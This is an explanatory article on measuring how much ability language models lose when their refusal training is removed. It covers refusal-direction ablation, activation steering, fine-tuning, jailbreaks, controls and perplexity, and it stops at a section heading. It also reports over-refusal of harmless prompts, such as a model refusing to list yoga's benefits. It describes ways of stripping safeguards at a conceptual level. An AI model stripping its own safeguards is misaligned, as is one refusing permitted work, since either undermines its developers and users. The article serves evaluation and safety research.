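# Measuring the Capability Cost of Removing Safety Behavior from Language Models

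## Safety training, its removal, and why the side effects are measured

The capability cost of removing safety behavior from a language model is the ability the model loses when someone makes it stop refusing harmful requests. Companies train chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Several methods undo that training, and the people who publish them often say the model remains as good at everything else. Researchers can test that claim by measuring the side effects.

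### From text to probabilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If ℓ(t) is the logit of token t, then

P(t | text so far) = exp(ℓ(t)) / Σ exp(ℓ(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution.

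Suppose a toy vocabulary has three tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "The", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the logit of "Sorry" to −1, with the other two unchanged, reduces its probability to about 0.09 and raises "Sure" to 0.67 and "The" to 0.24. Because the probabilities must sum to one, changing one token's logit changes the probability of every token.

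To write an answer, software picks a token from the distribution (the likeliest one, or a random draw), appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which becomes too small to handle after several hundred tokens. Researchers therefore use log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, which they can add instead of multiplying. A probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −0.69, and 0.01 has −4.61, so values closer to zero mean more probable tokens. Log-probabilities are sensitive to small changes in a model because they can shift well before the chosen words change.

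### Safety training and refusal

A language model is first trained on a huge body of text, after which it only continues text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples or rewards, so that it follows instructions and declines harmful ones. After safety training, a harmful request raises the probability of tokens that begin a refusal.

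Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define refusal as the mechanism by which a model returns a non-informative response to a query. Refusals can come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, or from a separate classifier that screens traffic on the company's servers. Someone who downloads the weights does not get the classifier, so only refusals that come from the weights are relevant here.

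Refusals are often easy to spot because they use stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", but they are more varied than the weapons example suggests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) assembled 11 sets of prompts that draw some form of non-compliance. These include harmful requests, questions too vague to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities and harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. An intervention meant to remove refusals of harmful requests may also affect the other kinds, some of which a user would want to keep.

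Some safety measures do not rely on refusal. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training text for gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. Removing such a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never acquired.

### Ways of removing refusals

A safety-removing intervention is any change to a model's weights, activations or prompt that makes it comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes between input and output.

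- Further fine-tuning continues the training, this time toward compliance, and can alter weights throughout the model.
- Weight edits change selected weights by direct calculation, with no training run. The best known is refusal-direction ablation, also called abliteration, which removes from the model's activations one direction associated with refusing.
- Activation steering leaves the stored weights alone and pushes the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs.
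- Prompt-level jailbreaks leave the whole model alone and reword or add to the request until the model answers it.

Fine-tuning, weight edits and activation edits all change the model, whereas a jailbreak changes only its input and does damage in a different way. Fine-tuning can overwrite skills unrelated to refusing, and it can also teach new ones. An edit to weights or activations affects every computation, even when the request is for a soup recipe, and it impairs anything else that relied on the removed direction.

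A jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any loss of capability lasts only while the jailbreak text is in the conversation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of a small Qwen model as it processed one such text, a string of characters appended to harmful requests. In the components that contributed most to refusal, attention shifted from the request to the appended string. This result covers only one string in one model, but a model that attends less to a question could plausibly answer it worse. Researchers have measured drops in answer quality under jailbreaks, which they call the "jailbreak tax".

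Ordinary test questions are enough for an edited model, meaning one whose weights or activations someone has changed, because the edit is always present. When testing a jailbreak, the questions have to include it, or the test measures the original model.

### The single-direction finding

Much of the current interest in capability cost goes back to that same 2024 paper. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found a single direction in each model's activations that controlled refusal. Erasing it lowered refusal rates on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions as well. One model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

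They also wrote that the removal had "minimal effect on other capabilities", based mainly on benchmark scores that barely changed, except on a test of truthfulness. They called the work closer to an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the direction. Of their measures of whether an edited model still makes sense, they wrote that "we consider each metric used flawed in various ways". They also did not know what the direction represents. It might encode refusal, or something like "harm" or "danger". If it encodes danger, removing it could take away part of the model's representation of danger. The model might then do worse at moderating content or warning about drug interactions, and few general benchmarks would detect the change.

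In later work, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as multi-dimensional cones of such directions. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different categories of refusal, but steering along any of them had much the same effect. Steering toward refusal made models refuse more of both harmful and harmless prompts.

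### Estimating what a misuser would have

The need to measure the side effects of removing safety training is most pressing for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and alter. Developers had customarily reported how often such a model refuses unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) saw "one key flaw" in this practice: it studies the released version of the model, which a determined attacker will alter.

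OpenAI's results for gpt-oss show how misleading the released version's test scores can be. The model scored 0.0 on one biology test with long written answers because it refused, so the score does not measure its knowledge of biology. OpenAI therefore trained a version that refused almost nothing, and found that this version could keep its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI then trained versions specifically for biology and for hacking. Biology scores rose, partly because the model no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable, so a well-funded misuser may end up with a net gain in capability. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

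The capability cost is the original model's ability minus the edited model's. To estimate what a misuser would have, an evaluator subtracts this cost from the original model's ability. For this purpose, overstating the cost is worse than understating it. If the estimate is too high, for example because the evaluator removed the refusals clumsily and damaged other abilities, a careful misuser would be more capable than the evaluation suggests. The developer may then publish weights that can't be recalled. Understating the cost leads to extra testing or an unnecessarily withheld release. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, weighs the two errors the same way, stating that missing a harmful capability "carries greater consequences than conducting additional testing".

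Overstating the danger is the less serious error, but it still does harm, and it is easy to make because a compliant answer looks alarming whether or not it is any good. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a case in which removing one direction raised a model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Anyone who measured only compliance would have reported a large new danger.

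### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Companies also need non-refusing models for their own tests. To learn whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they have to ask it, and a safety-trained model refuses. Frontier Model Forum members therefore keep "low-refusal" versions for assessment only. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, calls for giving evaluation teams the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" model if one exists. It also calls for staff to check for refusals that could make capability estimates too low.

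Here the evaluator uses the non-refusing model as a stand-in to find out what the original could do if it did not refuse, and has to add C to the stand-in's score to get the answer. Underestimating C is now the dangerous mistake, since overestimating it would only bring in stricter safeguards early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stand-in scores 40 on a test where 45 would trigger those safeguards, and that removing the refusals lowered its score by 8 points. The original's true level is 48, but an evaluator who assumes the removal was harmless would report that it is below the threshold.

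Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model as one without safety measures that should be at least as capable as the finished model wherever neither refuses. The definition therefore assumes that removing safety behavior causes no loss of capability. They concede that such a model may not arise during development, since companies often train for helpfulness and refusal together and must then make a helpful-only version on purpose. Whether that version meets the definition, and whether it has stopped refusing, must be tested. They found that Meta had described some tests as run "without guardrails" although the models still refused.

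In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, Anthropic took several biological and chemical risk scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals would have lowered the results. That snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but refusals and underperformance both lower the scores, which makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

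As a precaution, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports the highest score that any snapshot, including the helpful-only version, reached on each of these tests. If removing the safeguards has reduced that version's abilities, an ordinary snapshot can make up the difference, but only where it agrees to answer. On a test of running online influence campaigns, Anthropic found the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 well below the ability needed to operate on its own, while the fully trained model refused. The refusal left no second score to correct a possible underestimate, so the finding depends on how much ability the helpful-only version kept.

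### Asking whether safety and ability are separable

The remaining reason to measure side effects is scientific. If removing refusal from a model changes nothing else, then refusal and capability are separate inside the model, at least in the part removed. If the model always loses capability too, the two rely on some of the same internal mechanisms.

There is a decent argument that safety behavior and general capability must share some parameters. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) argues that a model has to recognize what a harmful request means before it can refuse it, and that recognizing meaning is part of ordinary competence. Ponkshe and colleagues, in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), looked for a part of weight or activation space that served only safety and found none. The parts that strongly affected behavior amplified both useful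 and harmful behavior. Young, however, cites an estimate that the weights critical to safety make up about 3 percent of a model's parameters and are separate from those that serve general usefulness.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A model could recognize harmful requests using components it also uses for other tasks, but rely on a small, removable part to turn that recognition into a refusal. A small loss of capability would fit this explanation, but would be little evidence of whether the model still recognizes harmful requests.

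Underestimating the capability loss also does more harm than overestimating it when the question is whether safety behavior can be separated from capability. One method that removes safety behavior with little loss is enough to show that separation is possible, whereas a large loss shows only that the method used was destructive and that a gentler one may exist. If a test is too coarse to detect the damage, researchers will wrongly conclude that separation is possible. They will then have no reason to look for a gentler method, although that search would have exposed the error if they had overestimated the loss.

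## Stating what "harmless removal" claims and choosing the comparison

Whether a test is too coarse depends on the claim it has to support, and people who call a removal "harmless" do not all claim the same thing. The word means harmless to the model's abilities. A removal that is harmless in this sense is worse for the public, because a model that complies with every request and keeps its skills can do more damage than one that complies but answers badly. Wallace and colleagues were describing a risk when they wrote that an attacker could disable gpt-oss's refusals "without harming capabilities".

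### Four readings of the claim

Someone who says that removing refusals did no harm may mean any of these:

- Same outputs: on benign inputs, the edited model writes what the original would have written.
- Same scores: the edited model does as well as the original on benchmarks, whatever has happened to its wording.
- Same best performance: a person who prompts both models as skillfully as possible, with worked examples and room to reason, gets equally good results from each.
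- Full ability on refused tasks: on requests that the original turned down, the edited model does as well as if it had never learned to refuse.

Any two of these can come apart, as the invented cases below show.

| Holds | Fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same scores | Same outputs | The edited model gets the same exam questions right but now writes curt, unformatted emails. |
| Same best performance | Same outputs | It stops showing its working and gets more sums wrong. Told to show its working, it gets as many right as before. |
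| Same outputs | Full ability on refused tasks | Its recipes and essays match the original's word for word, but its answer to a once-refused question about locks is nonsense. |
| Same best performance | Same scores | It replies "Paris" where the grading software accepts only the letter B. One example of the format restores the score. |
| Same scores | Full ability on refused tasks | It does as well as ever on a general programming test but botches the security tasks that the original declined. |
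| Full ability on refused tasks | Same best performance | Further training has made it as good at security tasks as a model that never refused, and worse at translating Polish however one prompts it. |

If the outputs were identical on every benign input, the scores and the best performance on benign tasks would be identical too. But "same outputs" can only be tested on a sample of inputs, and that sample may not include the long worked problems where a loss would appear.

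A model's outputs can change without much change in its score. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment that removed a randomly chosen direction from a model's activations. Removing it changed the text of 42 out of 50 answers, but the number of answers showing the behavior under study fell only from 21 to 19.

Published claims mostly rest on benchmark scores, which may not be what the reader needs. A developer estimating what a misuser could do with the edited model needs to know its best performance and its ability on tasks the original model refuses, since a misuser cares about those tasks and will work hard on the prompts. A company that uses a non-refusing model as a stand-in in its dangerous-capability tests also needs to know the model's ability on those tasks. For the scientific question of whether refusal is separate from everything else in the model, outputs are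 the most informative, because they can reveal changes nobody thought to score.

### What a complete claim has to specify

A claim that someone could check might run as follows, with invented numbers. On benign questions in mathematics, coding and medicine, in the ordinary chat format, the edited model scores no more than 2 points below the original on any test. It also refuses at most 5 percent of a set of harmful requests that played no part in making the edit. That claim specifies five things:

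- the reference model, here the original;
- the inputs, including their format;
- the strength of the removal, stated as residual refusal, the share of harmful test requests that the model still refuses;
- the tolerated loss, which the evaluator has to fix before seeing the results;
- whether the limit applies to the average or to every task.

The choice of inputs can change whether removal appears harmless. The scores that barely changed for Arditi and colleagues came mostly from tests of knowledge and school mathematics. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four reasoning models on harder material: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and difficult reasoning puzzles. Scores generally fell after refusal-direction ablation. The two studies used different models, so test difficulty may not fully explain the different results. Still, a small disturbance has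 many chances to cause a wrong answer during a long chain of reasoning, so results on short questions don't establish that removal is harmless for longer reasoning.

Capability loss and the removal of refusal also need to be measured under the same conditions, including the prompt format. Arditi and colleagues tested refusal in the chat format but ran their benchmarks without it, following a public leaderboard. Their edited Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9 percent of harmful test requests without its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, but with only 4.4 percent when the prompt was present. Its benchmark scores had barely changed. Depending on the format, the same edit was therefore either an effective removal with little measured capability loss or hardly a removal at all.

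An average over several tests can hide losses on some of them. After the edit, Yi 34B lost 1.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, but gained 0.7 on science questions and 0.5 on school mathematics. Its average loss over the three tests was less than 0.1 points. Including the truthfulness test, on which it lost 3.5 points, raises the average loss to about 0.9. Both averages are accurate, but someone advertising the edit could report only the first.

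### Choosing the reference model

The original model is the natural reference for benign tasks, since it differs from the edited model only by the intervention. But its score already includes whatever safety training did to it. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the "safety tax" on reasoning as the drop in performance relative to the same model before safety training, or zero if there is no drop. An evaluator can therefore split the loss since that earlier stage into two parts:

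(before safety training − edited) = (before safety training − original) + (original − edited).

The last term is the capability cost measured against the original, safety-trained model. Suppose a model scored 70 on a reasoning test before safety training, 65 after it, and 66 once someone had removed the refusals. The removal has a capability cost of −1 against the original, which is a gain, but the model still scores 4 points lower than it did before safety training. An evaluator who reports only the gain might conclude that the edit improved the model, when it only recovered one of the five points lost in safety training.

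The size of the tax seems to depend on the training. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that scores on three reasoning benchmarks fell significantly after safety training, and fell further when the training data consisted of direct refusals. But *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports negligible differences on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and everyday physics when the components of the refusals in the training data varied. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a trade-off. That seems right, so nobody should fill in the missing term with a figure from another model.

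A pretrained base model, which has had no fine-tuning, is a poor reference for measuring capability loss because the comparison mixes the effects of safety training with those of learning to follow instructions and reason at length. The base model is useful mainly for interpreting gaps in the edited model's knowledge. If the base model shows no sign of knowing something under any prompting, the edited model's ignorance of it is weak evidence of damage.

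The original model can't serve as the baseline on tasks it refuses, because its score there mostly reflects refusals. The right comparison is an otherwise identical model that never learned to refuse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that, without this baseline, we can't tell whether a jailbroken model designs a bomb poorly because the jailbreak damaged it or because it could never do better. They ask developers to give researchers access to such models, which outsiders can rarely get.

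"Otherwise the same" is a strict condition. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two styles of safety training using two pairs of models. The models in the first pair have the same architecture, pretraining text and training apart from the safety training. The models in the second pair, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in architecture, data and general ability. The results were broadly similar in both pairs, but a difference can be attributed to safety training only in the first pair.

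Wallace and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of o3 in their study of gpt-oss as an upper bound on what an attacker could already get out of a closed model. This comparison is sensible for deciding whether a release makes the world more dangerous. But it cannot measure how much capability gpt-oss loses when its refusals are removed, because o3 is a different model.

### Controls

An evaluator can measure how much changed by comparing the modified model with a reference model. The evaluator also needs a control to tell whether the difference comes from removing refusal in particular or from changing the model in any way.

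The usual control for an edit that removes a direction is to remove a random direction and look for the same effects. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any given one. The cosine of the angle between them (0 for perpendicular, 1 for identical) is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions, which is 0.02 when d is 2,500. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports values of about that size in a small Qwen model. Removing a random direction is the same kind of edit as the real one, but it leaves the refusal direction almost intact.

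Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, ran this control on six open models. They mainly studied whether a model can recognize that someone else inserted the opening of one of its answers, but they also gave each version 1,000 MMLU questions to check that their edits had not simply broken the models. The table gives each original model's score in percent and the change in points after each edit.

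| Model | Original score | Change without refusal direction | Change without random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

Eleven of the twelve edited scores are within 0.7 points of the original model's score, and with 1,000 questions, chance could easily produce differences that small. The exception is Qwen3-32B, which lost 2.1 points when its refusal direction was removed. Removing a random direction as a control raised its score by 0.1 points, which suggests that the loss is specific to removing the refusal direction, though a drop of that size on one sample of questions could still be noise.

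If both edits had lowered every score by ten points, the likely cause would be the technique of removing directions, whereas if only the refusal edit had done so, the cause would be the loss of the refusal direction itself. Nearly every score in the table was unchanged, which rules out the worry that this kind of edit generally wrecks a model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. It doesn't show that removing refusal leaves the model's other capabilities intact, because MMLU may not detect the damage. Nguyen and colleagues allowed only four tokens per answer, enough for a letter, so they didn't test long reasoning or writing.

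Their main experiment is good evidence that MMLU can fail to detect the loss of a behavior. They measured how often a model said it had intended an answer, comparing answers it had written in full with answers whose opening someone had planted. For Qwen3-14B, the rate was 41.8 percentage points higher when the model had written the whole answer. Removing a random direction, which was supposed to be a neutral edit, erased this difference. It fell to −3.1 on average over ten such directions, while MMLU moved by only 0.6.

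For Gemma-3-12B, the search found no refusal direction that stayed within the limits on how far it could shift the model's outputs. Nguyen and colleagues used a different edit and concluded that it removed "substantial benign behavioral signal alongside refusal". The success rate for getting harmful answers rose by only 10.6 points. MMLU went from 71.2 to 71.3, so anyone who looked only at that score would have judged the removal harmless, even though the edit removed little refusal and disturbed a good deal of other behavior.

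Random directions are also a fairly weak comparison. A model's activations usually have only a small component along a random direction, so removing it deletes less than removing a direction the model relies on. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of refusals on politically sensitive topics, includes directions for sentiment and formality, which are stronger controls because they carry information that a model uses.

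Other interventions need different controls. For fine-tuning, a suitable control is the same amount of further training on material unrelated to refusal, and for a jailbreak, it is irrelevant text of the same length. Arditi and colleagues used this kind of control for an appended string, comparing it with random strings to separate its effect from the effect of appending any text.

### Cost at a stated level of removal

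Any intervention can look harmless if it is weak enough. An edit that leaves the model unchanged preserves all of its capabilities and all of its refusals. A measured capability loss therefore means little without a measure of how often the edited model still refuses.

Plotting capability loss against the share of refusals removed gives a curve, with one point for each strength of the intervention. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* describes the typical shape in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most refusals persisted at low strength and were gone at medium strength, and at high strength the model's text began to lose coherence. The curve therefore stays low at first and climbs steeply at its right-hand edge, where no refusals are left to remove and extra strength only does damage. It is less certain how flat the early part is, because subtler losses could begin before the text becomes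 noticeably incoherent.

A comparison of two removal methods should use the same residual refusal rate or, better, the full curves of capability loss against refusals removed. Comparing them at different points on their curves is a common mistake. Suppose one edit removes 40 percent of refusals and lowers the capability score by 0.3 points, while another removes 95 percent and lowers it by 1.5 points. The first edit might lower the score by 5 points if pushed to 95 percent removal, so its smaller loss at 40 percent doesn't show that it is less damaging. For estimating what a careful misuser would have, the relevant figure is the smallest capability loss that any known method achieves at a given level of removal.

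The horizontal axis can also measure removal in several ways. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) plots the refusal rate after the edit (residual refusal), the absolute drop, and the fraction of the original refusals removed. If one model's refusal rate falls from 95 to 30 percent and another's falls from 60 to 30 percent, their residual refusal is the same, but the drops are 65 and 30 points, and the fractions removed are 68 and 50 percent. Residual refusal is the most useful of the three for judging danger, but it should be reported with the original model's refusal rate. Otherwise, a model that seldom refused before the edit will look like a successful removal.

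Young used the same curve but capped the disturbance and compared how much refusal was left. The cap applied to the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, at the first token of the answer. Changing the cap changed several conclusions about which newer models resist removal, so a single cap is not enough. The cap also did not limit the loss of capability. Young also tested every unedited model, which revealed that one edit had increased refusal.

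The choice of harmful requests also affects the results. Young used 972 requests that had not been used to choose the edits. After one kind of edit, the newer Gemma model refused more often overall than the older one, but that difference came from a single collection of requests for malicious code and reversed on the public test sets. The method of detecting refusals adds further uncertainty, since keyword counts and an automatic judge differed by an average of 7 points per model.

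Across different methods, success rate and loss of accuracy may not be related at all. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks and found no clear correlation between how often a jailbreak got an answer and how much it reduced accuracy. Some jailbreaks with similar success rates reduced accuracy by very different amounts. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the methods tested included some that worked in over 99 percent of cases, and the largest drop in accuracy was 26 percent. A new method's success rate therefore can't be used to predict how much it will reduce accuracy.

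### Lost refusal and lost ability on one scale

Residual refusal and benchmark accuracy are measured in different units, so it is hard to say whether an intervention removed more refusal than ability. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) offer a way to compare them in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. A recurrent-depth model passes its internal state through the same block of weights several times, and whoever runs the model can choose fewer loops to save money. The study found that running fewer loops also weakens refusal. This is an unintended side effect, but the measurement works equally well for deliberate removal.

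They began by subtracting the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses from the share of harmful prompts it refuses, and called the result the refusal gap. The gap is zero both for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. Counting only refusals of harmful prompts can make a broken model look very safe. When they cut an ordinary Qwen model down to a quarter of its layers, it refused 95 percent of harmful prompts and 99 percent of harmless ones, and solved none of the 120 school mathematics problems.

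Next they divided each quantity by its value at full depth. With one loop instead of four, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking solved 0.308 of the mathematics problems, down from 0.775, so it kept about 40 percent of its accuracy. Its refusal gap fell from 0.827 to 0.133, so it kept 16 percent of that gap. The share of the refusal gap kept minus the share of accuracy kept is −0.237, with a 95 percent interval from −0.430 to −0.046. The whole interval is below zero, so the model lost a larger share of its refusal gap than of its mathematics accuracy. For two related models the difference was −0.194 and −0.090, but both intervals included zero, so it is unproven which of the two fell more in those models.

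Ordinary models showed the opposite pattern. With two layers removed, the Qwen model kept 89 percent of its refusal gap and 63 percent of its mathematical ability, a difference of +0.269 with an interval entirely above zero. This control shows that refusal isn't always the first ability a model loses when computation is removed.

The one-loop results are based on fairly few answers. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a filter for garbled text left 98 of 260 harmful prompts and 75 of 200 harmless ones. The scale also treats losing half the refusal gap as equivalent to losing half the mathematics score, and one mathematics test is the only measure of general ability. Anyone using the method should report the shares of refusal and ability that a model kept, along with the difference between them, because a difference of −0.5 could mean that the model kept half its refusal and all its ability, or a tenth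 of its refusal and 60 percent of its ability.

### When refusals count as wrong answers

Removing refusals can raise a model's score without making it any more capable. Most benchmarks mark a refusal as a wrong answer, and safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless test questions. If a model refuses a fraction r of the questions and gets a fraction a of the others right, then

score = (1 − r) × a.

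Suppose the original model refuses 10 percent of the questions on a biology test and gets 80 percent of the rest right. With refusals counted as wrong, it scores 72 percent. The edited model refuses nothing and gets 76 percent right, so its score is 4 points higher even though its accuracy on the questions it answers is 4 points lower. If the refused questions were about as hard as the others, the edit made the model worse at biology despite the higher score.

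*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much counting refusals as wrong can lower a score. Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions on MedQA, a medical licensing test. Its score was the lowest of the four models in the study when refusals were counted as wrong (79.7 percent), and the highest when only answered questions were counted (96.6 percent). Many of the refusals were blocks that returned no text, so the study doesn't measure what editing the weights would do, but the scoring arithmetic is the same.

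Dropping the refused questions does not fully solve the problem, because a model does not refuse at random. Preclinical science questions made up 92 percent of Fable 5's refusals on MedQA but 45 percent of the questions it answered. Its score would have stayed at 79.7 percent if it had answered every refused question wrongly, and risen to about 97 percent if it had answered them all correctly. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because the other three models all correctly answered most of the questions it missed.

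The simplest remedy is to record refusals as a separate outcome and compare the original and edited models on the questions that both answered. The edited model's results on questions that only it answered are evidence about formerly refused tasks, and should be compared with those of a reference model that does not refuse. On many general tests the correction will be tiny. The three other models in the study refused none of the questions on its rare-disease benchmark and at most 0.4 percent on its other text benchmarks. The correction matters most in biology, medicine and security, where refusals are common and the stakes of a wrong estimate are highest.

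A developer can also measure the confound directly by testing the same weights with and without safeguards. Anthropic has such a pair in Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It tests Mythos 5.1, which has the looser safeguards, to measure the model's underlying capabilities, and Fable 5.1 to see what the general public will get. Because the weights are identical, any difference between their scores on the same test, beyond chance, comes from the safeguards.

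## Perplexity on ordinary text

The easiest way to look for damage in an edited model is to check how well it still predicts ordinary text, because nobody has to write questions or grade answers. The evaluator runs the original and edited models over the same passages and compares the probabilities they assign to each actual next token. Perplexity summarizes those probabilities as one number per model.

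### From log-probabilities to perplexity

For a text of N tokens, the average negative log-probability per token is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token i | all tokens before it).

Researchers call L the cross-entropy or the mean loss and measure it in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Perplexity is exp(L).

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8 to four successive tokens. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22. They average 1.15, so the perplexity is exp(1.15), or about 3.16. Perplexity is often read as the effective number of equally likely options at each token.

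If the mean loss rises from 2.00 to 2.05 nats, perplexity rises from 7.39 to 7.77, or about 5 percent. Adding Δ nats to the loss multiplies perplexity by exp(Δ), which is close to 1 + Δ when Δ is small. A rise of 0.01 nats therefore raises perplexity by about 1 percent, whatever the starting loss. This makes it easy to compare papers that report losses with papers that report perplexities.

### Choosing the text, the context length and the tokenizer

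Perplexity is hard to interpret without knowing which text it was measured on. Web text is plentiful and varied, but a chat model is normally used with a chat format and may predict text outside that format badly. Arditi and colleagues measured a loss of 5.975 nats on web text for the unedited Gemma 7B chat model, a perplexity of about 390. Its loss on answers in the chat format was 2.336 nats, a perplexity of about 10. With chat data, evaluators usually count the loss only on the answer, not on the user's request.

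A third option is to score the edited model on answers that the original model wrote. The original assigns high probabilities to its own answers, so almost any change to the model raises the loss. This increase, which can be called "teacher-forced divergence", measures how far the edited model has moved from the original more than how well it predicts text.

The text should also differ from any material used to make the edit. *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* (2026) reports that two models had lower perplexity on a Wikipedia test set after 30 percent compression than before. The compression method had used the training portion of the same dataset, so the compressed models had specialized in that kind of text.

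Perplexity depends on passage length because the first tokens of a passage are the hardest to predict. For example, a model might have an average loss of 3.0 nats per token on the first 100 tokens of a passage and 2.0 on the rest. Its mean loss would be 2.5 on 200-token passages, for a perplexity of 12.2, and 2.05 on 2,000-token passages, for a perplexity of 7.8. A comparison between two models therefore needs to use the same passage length for both. Short passages also cannot show whether an edit has impaired a model's use of distant context.

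Perplexities from models with different tokenizers are not comparable, because perplexity is based on the average loss per token and different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 2,500 nats on the same page. One splits the page into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 12.2, while the other splits it into 1,250 and has a perplexity of 7.4. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead gives both models the same score. Removing refusals usually does not change the tokenizer, so this problem affects rankings of edited models from different families but not comparisons between an edited model and its original.

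### Losses measured after refusal removal

Arditi and colleagues measured the loss of their 13 models before and after refusal-direction ablation. They used The Pile, a large collection of mostly web text; Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers; and each original model's own answers to 100 Alpaca instructions. The table summarizes their figures in nats.

| Text | Loss of original models | Average change | Range of changes | Models whose loss rose |
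|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, no chat format | 1.86 to 5.98 | +0.004 | −0.017 to +0.027 | 7 of 13 |
| Alpaca, chat format | 1.56 to 2.34 | +0.010 | −0.023 to +0.037 | 9 of 13 |
| Original model's own answers | 0.07 to 0.28 | +0.023 | +0.003 to +0.068 | 13 of 13 |

The effect on web text is tiny. Nearly half the models improved slightly, and the largest rise in perplexity was 2.7 percent. On the models' own answers, however, every model's loss rose. Yi 34B's rose by about a third, from 0.191 to 0.259, while its loss on web text rose by only 0.010.

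Ablation was also compared with activation steering and fine-tuning on one model, Llama-3 8B. All three methods cut the refusal rate on the test requests from 95 percent to 1 percent or less, so they are compared at nearly the same level of removal.

| Llama-3 8B | The Pile | Alpaca | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.348 | 1.912 | 0.195 |
| Refusal-direction ablation | 2.362 | 1.944 | 0.213 |
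| Activation steering | 2.469 | 1.912 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.382 | 1.626 | 0.273 |

On Alpaca, ablation appeared to be the most damaging of the three methods and steering appeared harmless. On the other two texts, steering did the most damage, and it more than doubled the loss on the model's own answers. Fine-tuning cut the Alpaca perplexity from 6.8 to 5.1 but made the model worse at predicting both web text and its own earlier answers. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the Alpaca improvement reflects a resemblance between the fine-tuning examples and Alpaca's answers rather than a gain in ability.

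A later study, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found an equally small effect on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Ablation increased the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.7 percent, or 0.007 nats, from 8.65 to 8.71, while the refusal rate fell from 99 to 2 percent.

The two control edits, which removed other directions, show that models with similar perplexity can differ widely in capability. One edit raised perplexity to 9.17 and the other to 9.21, a difference of less than half a percent. But on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, the first model scored 49.6 percent and the second 32.8, compared with 52.4 for the original.

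### Where perplexity works well

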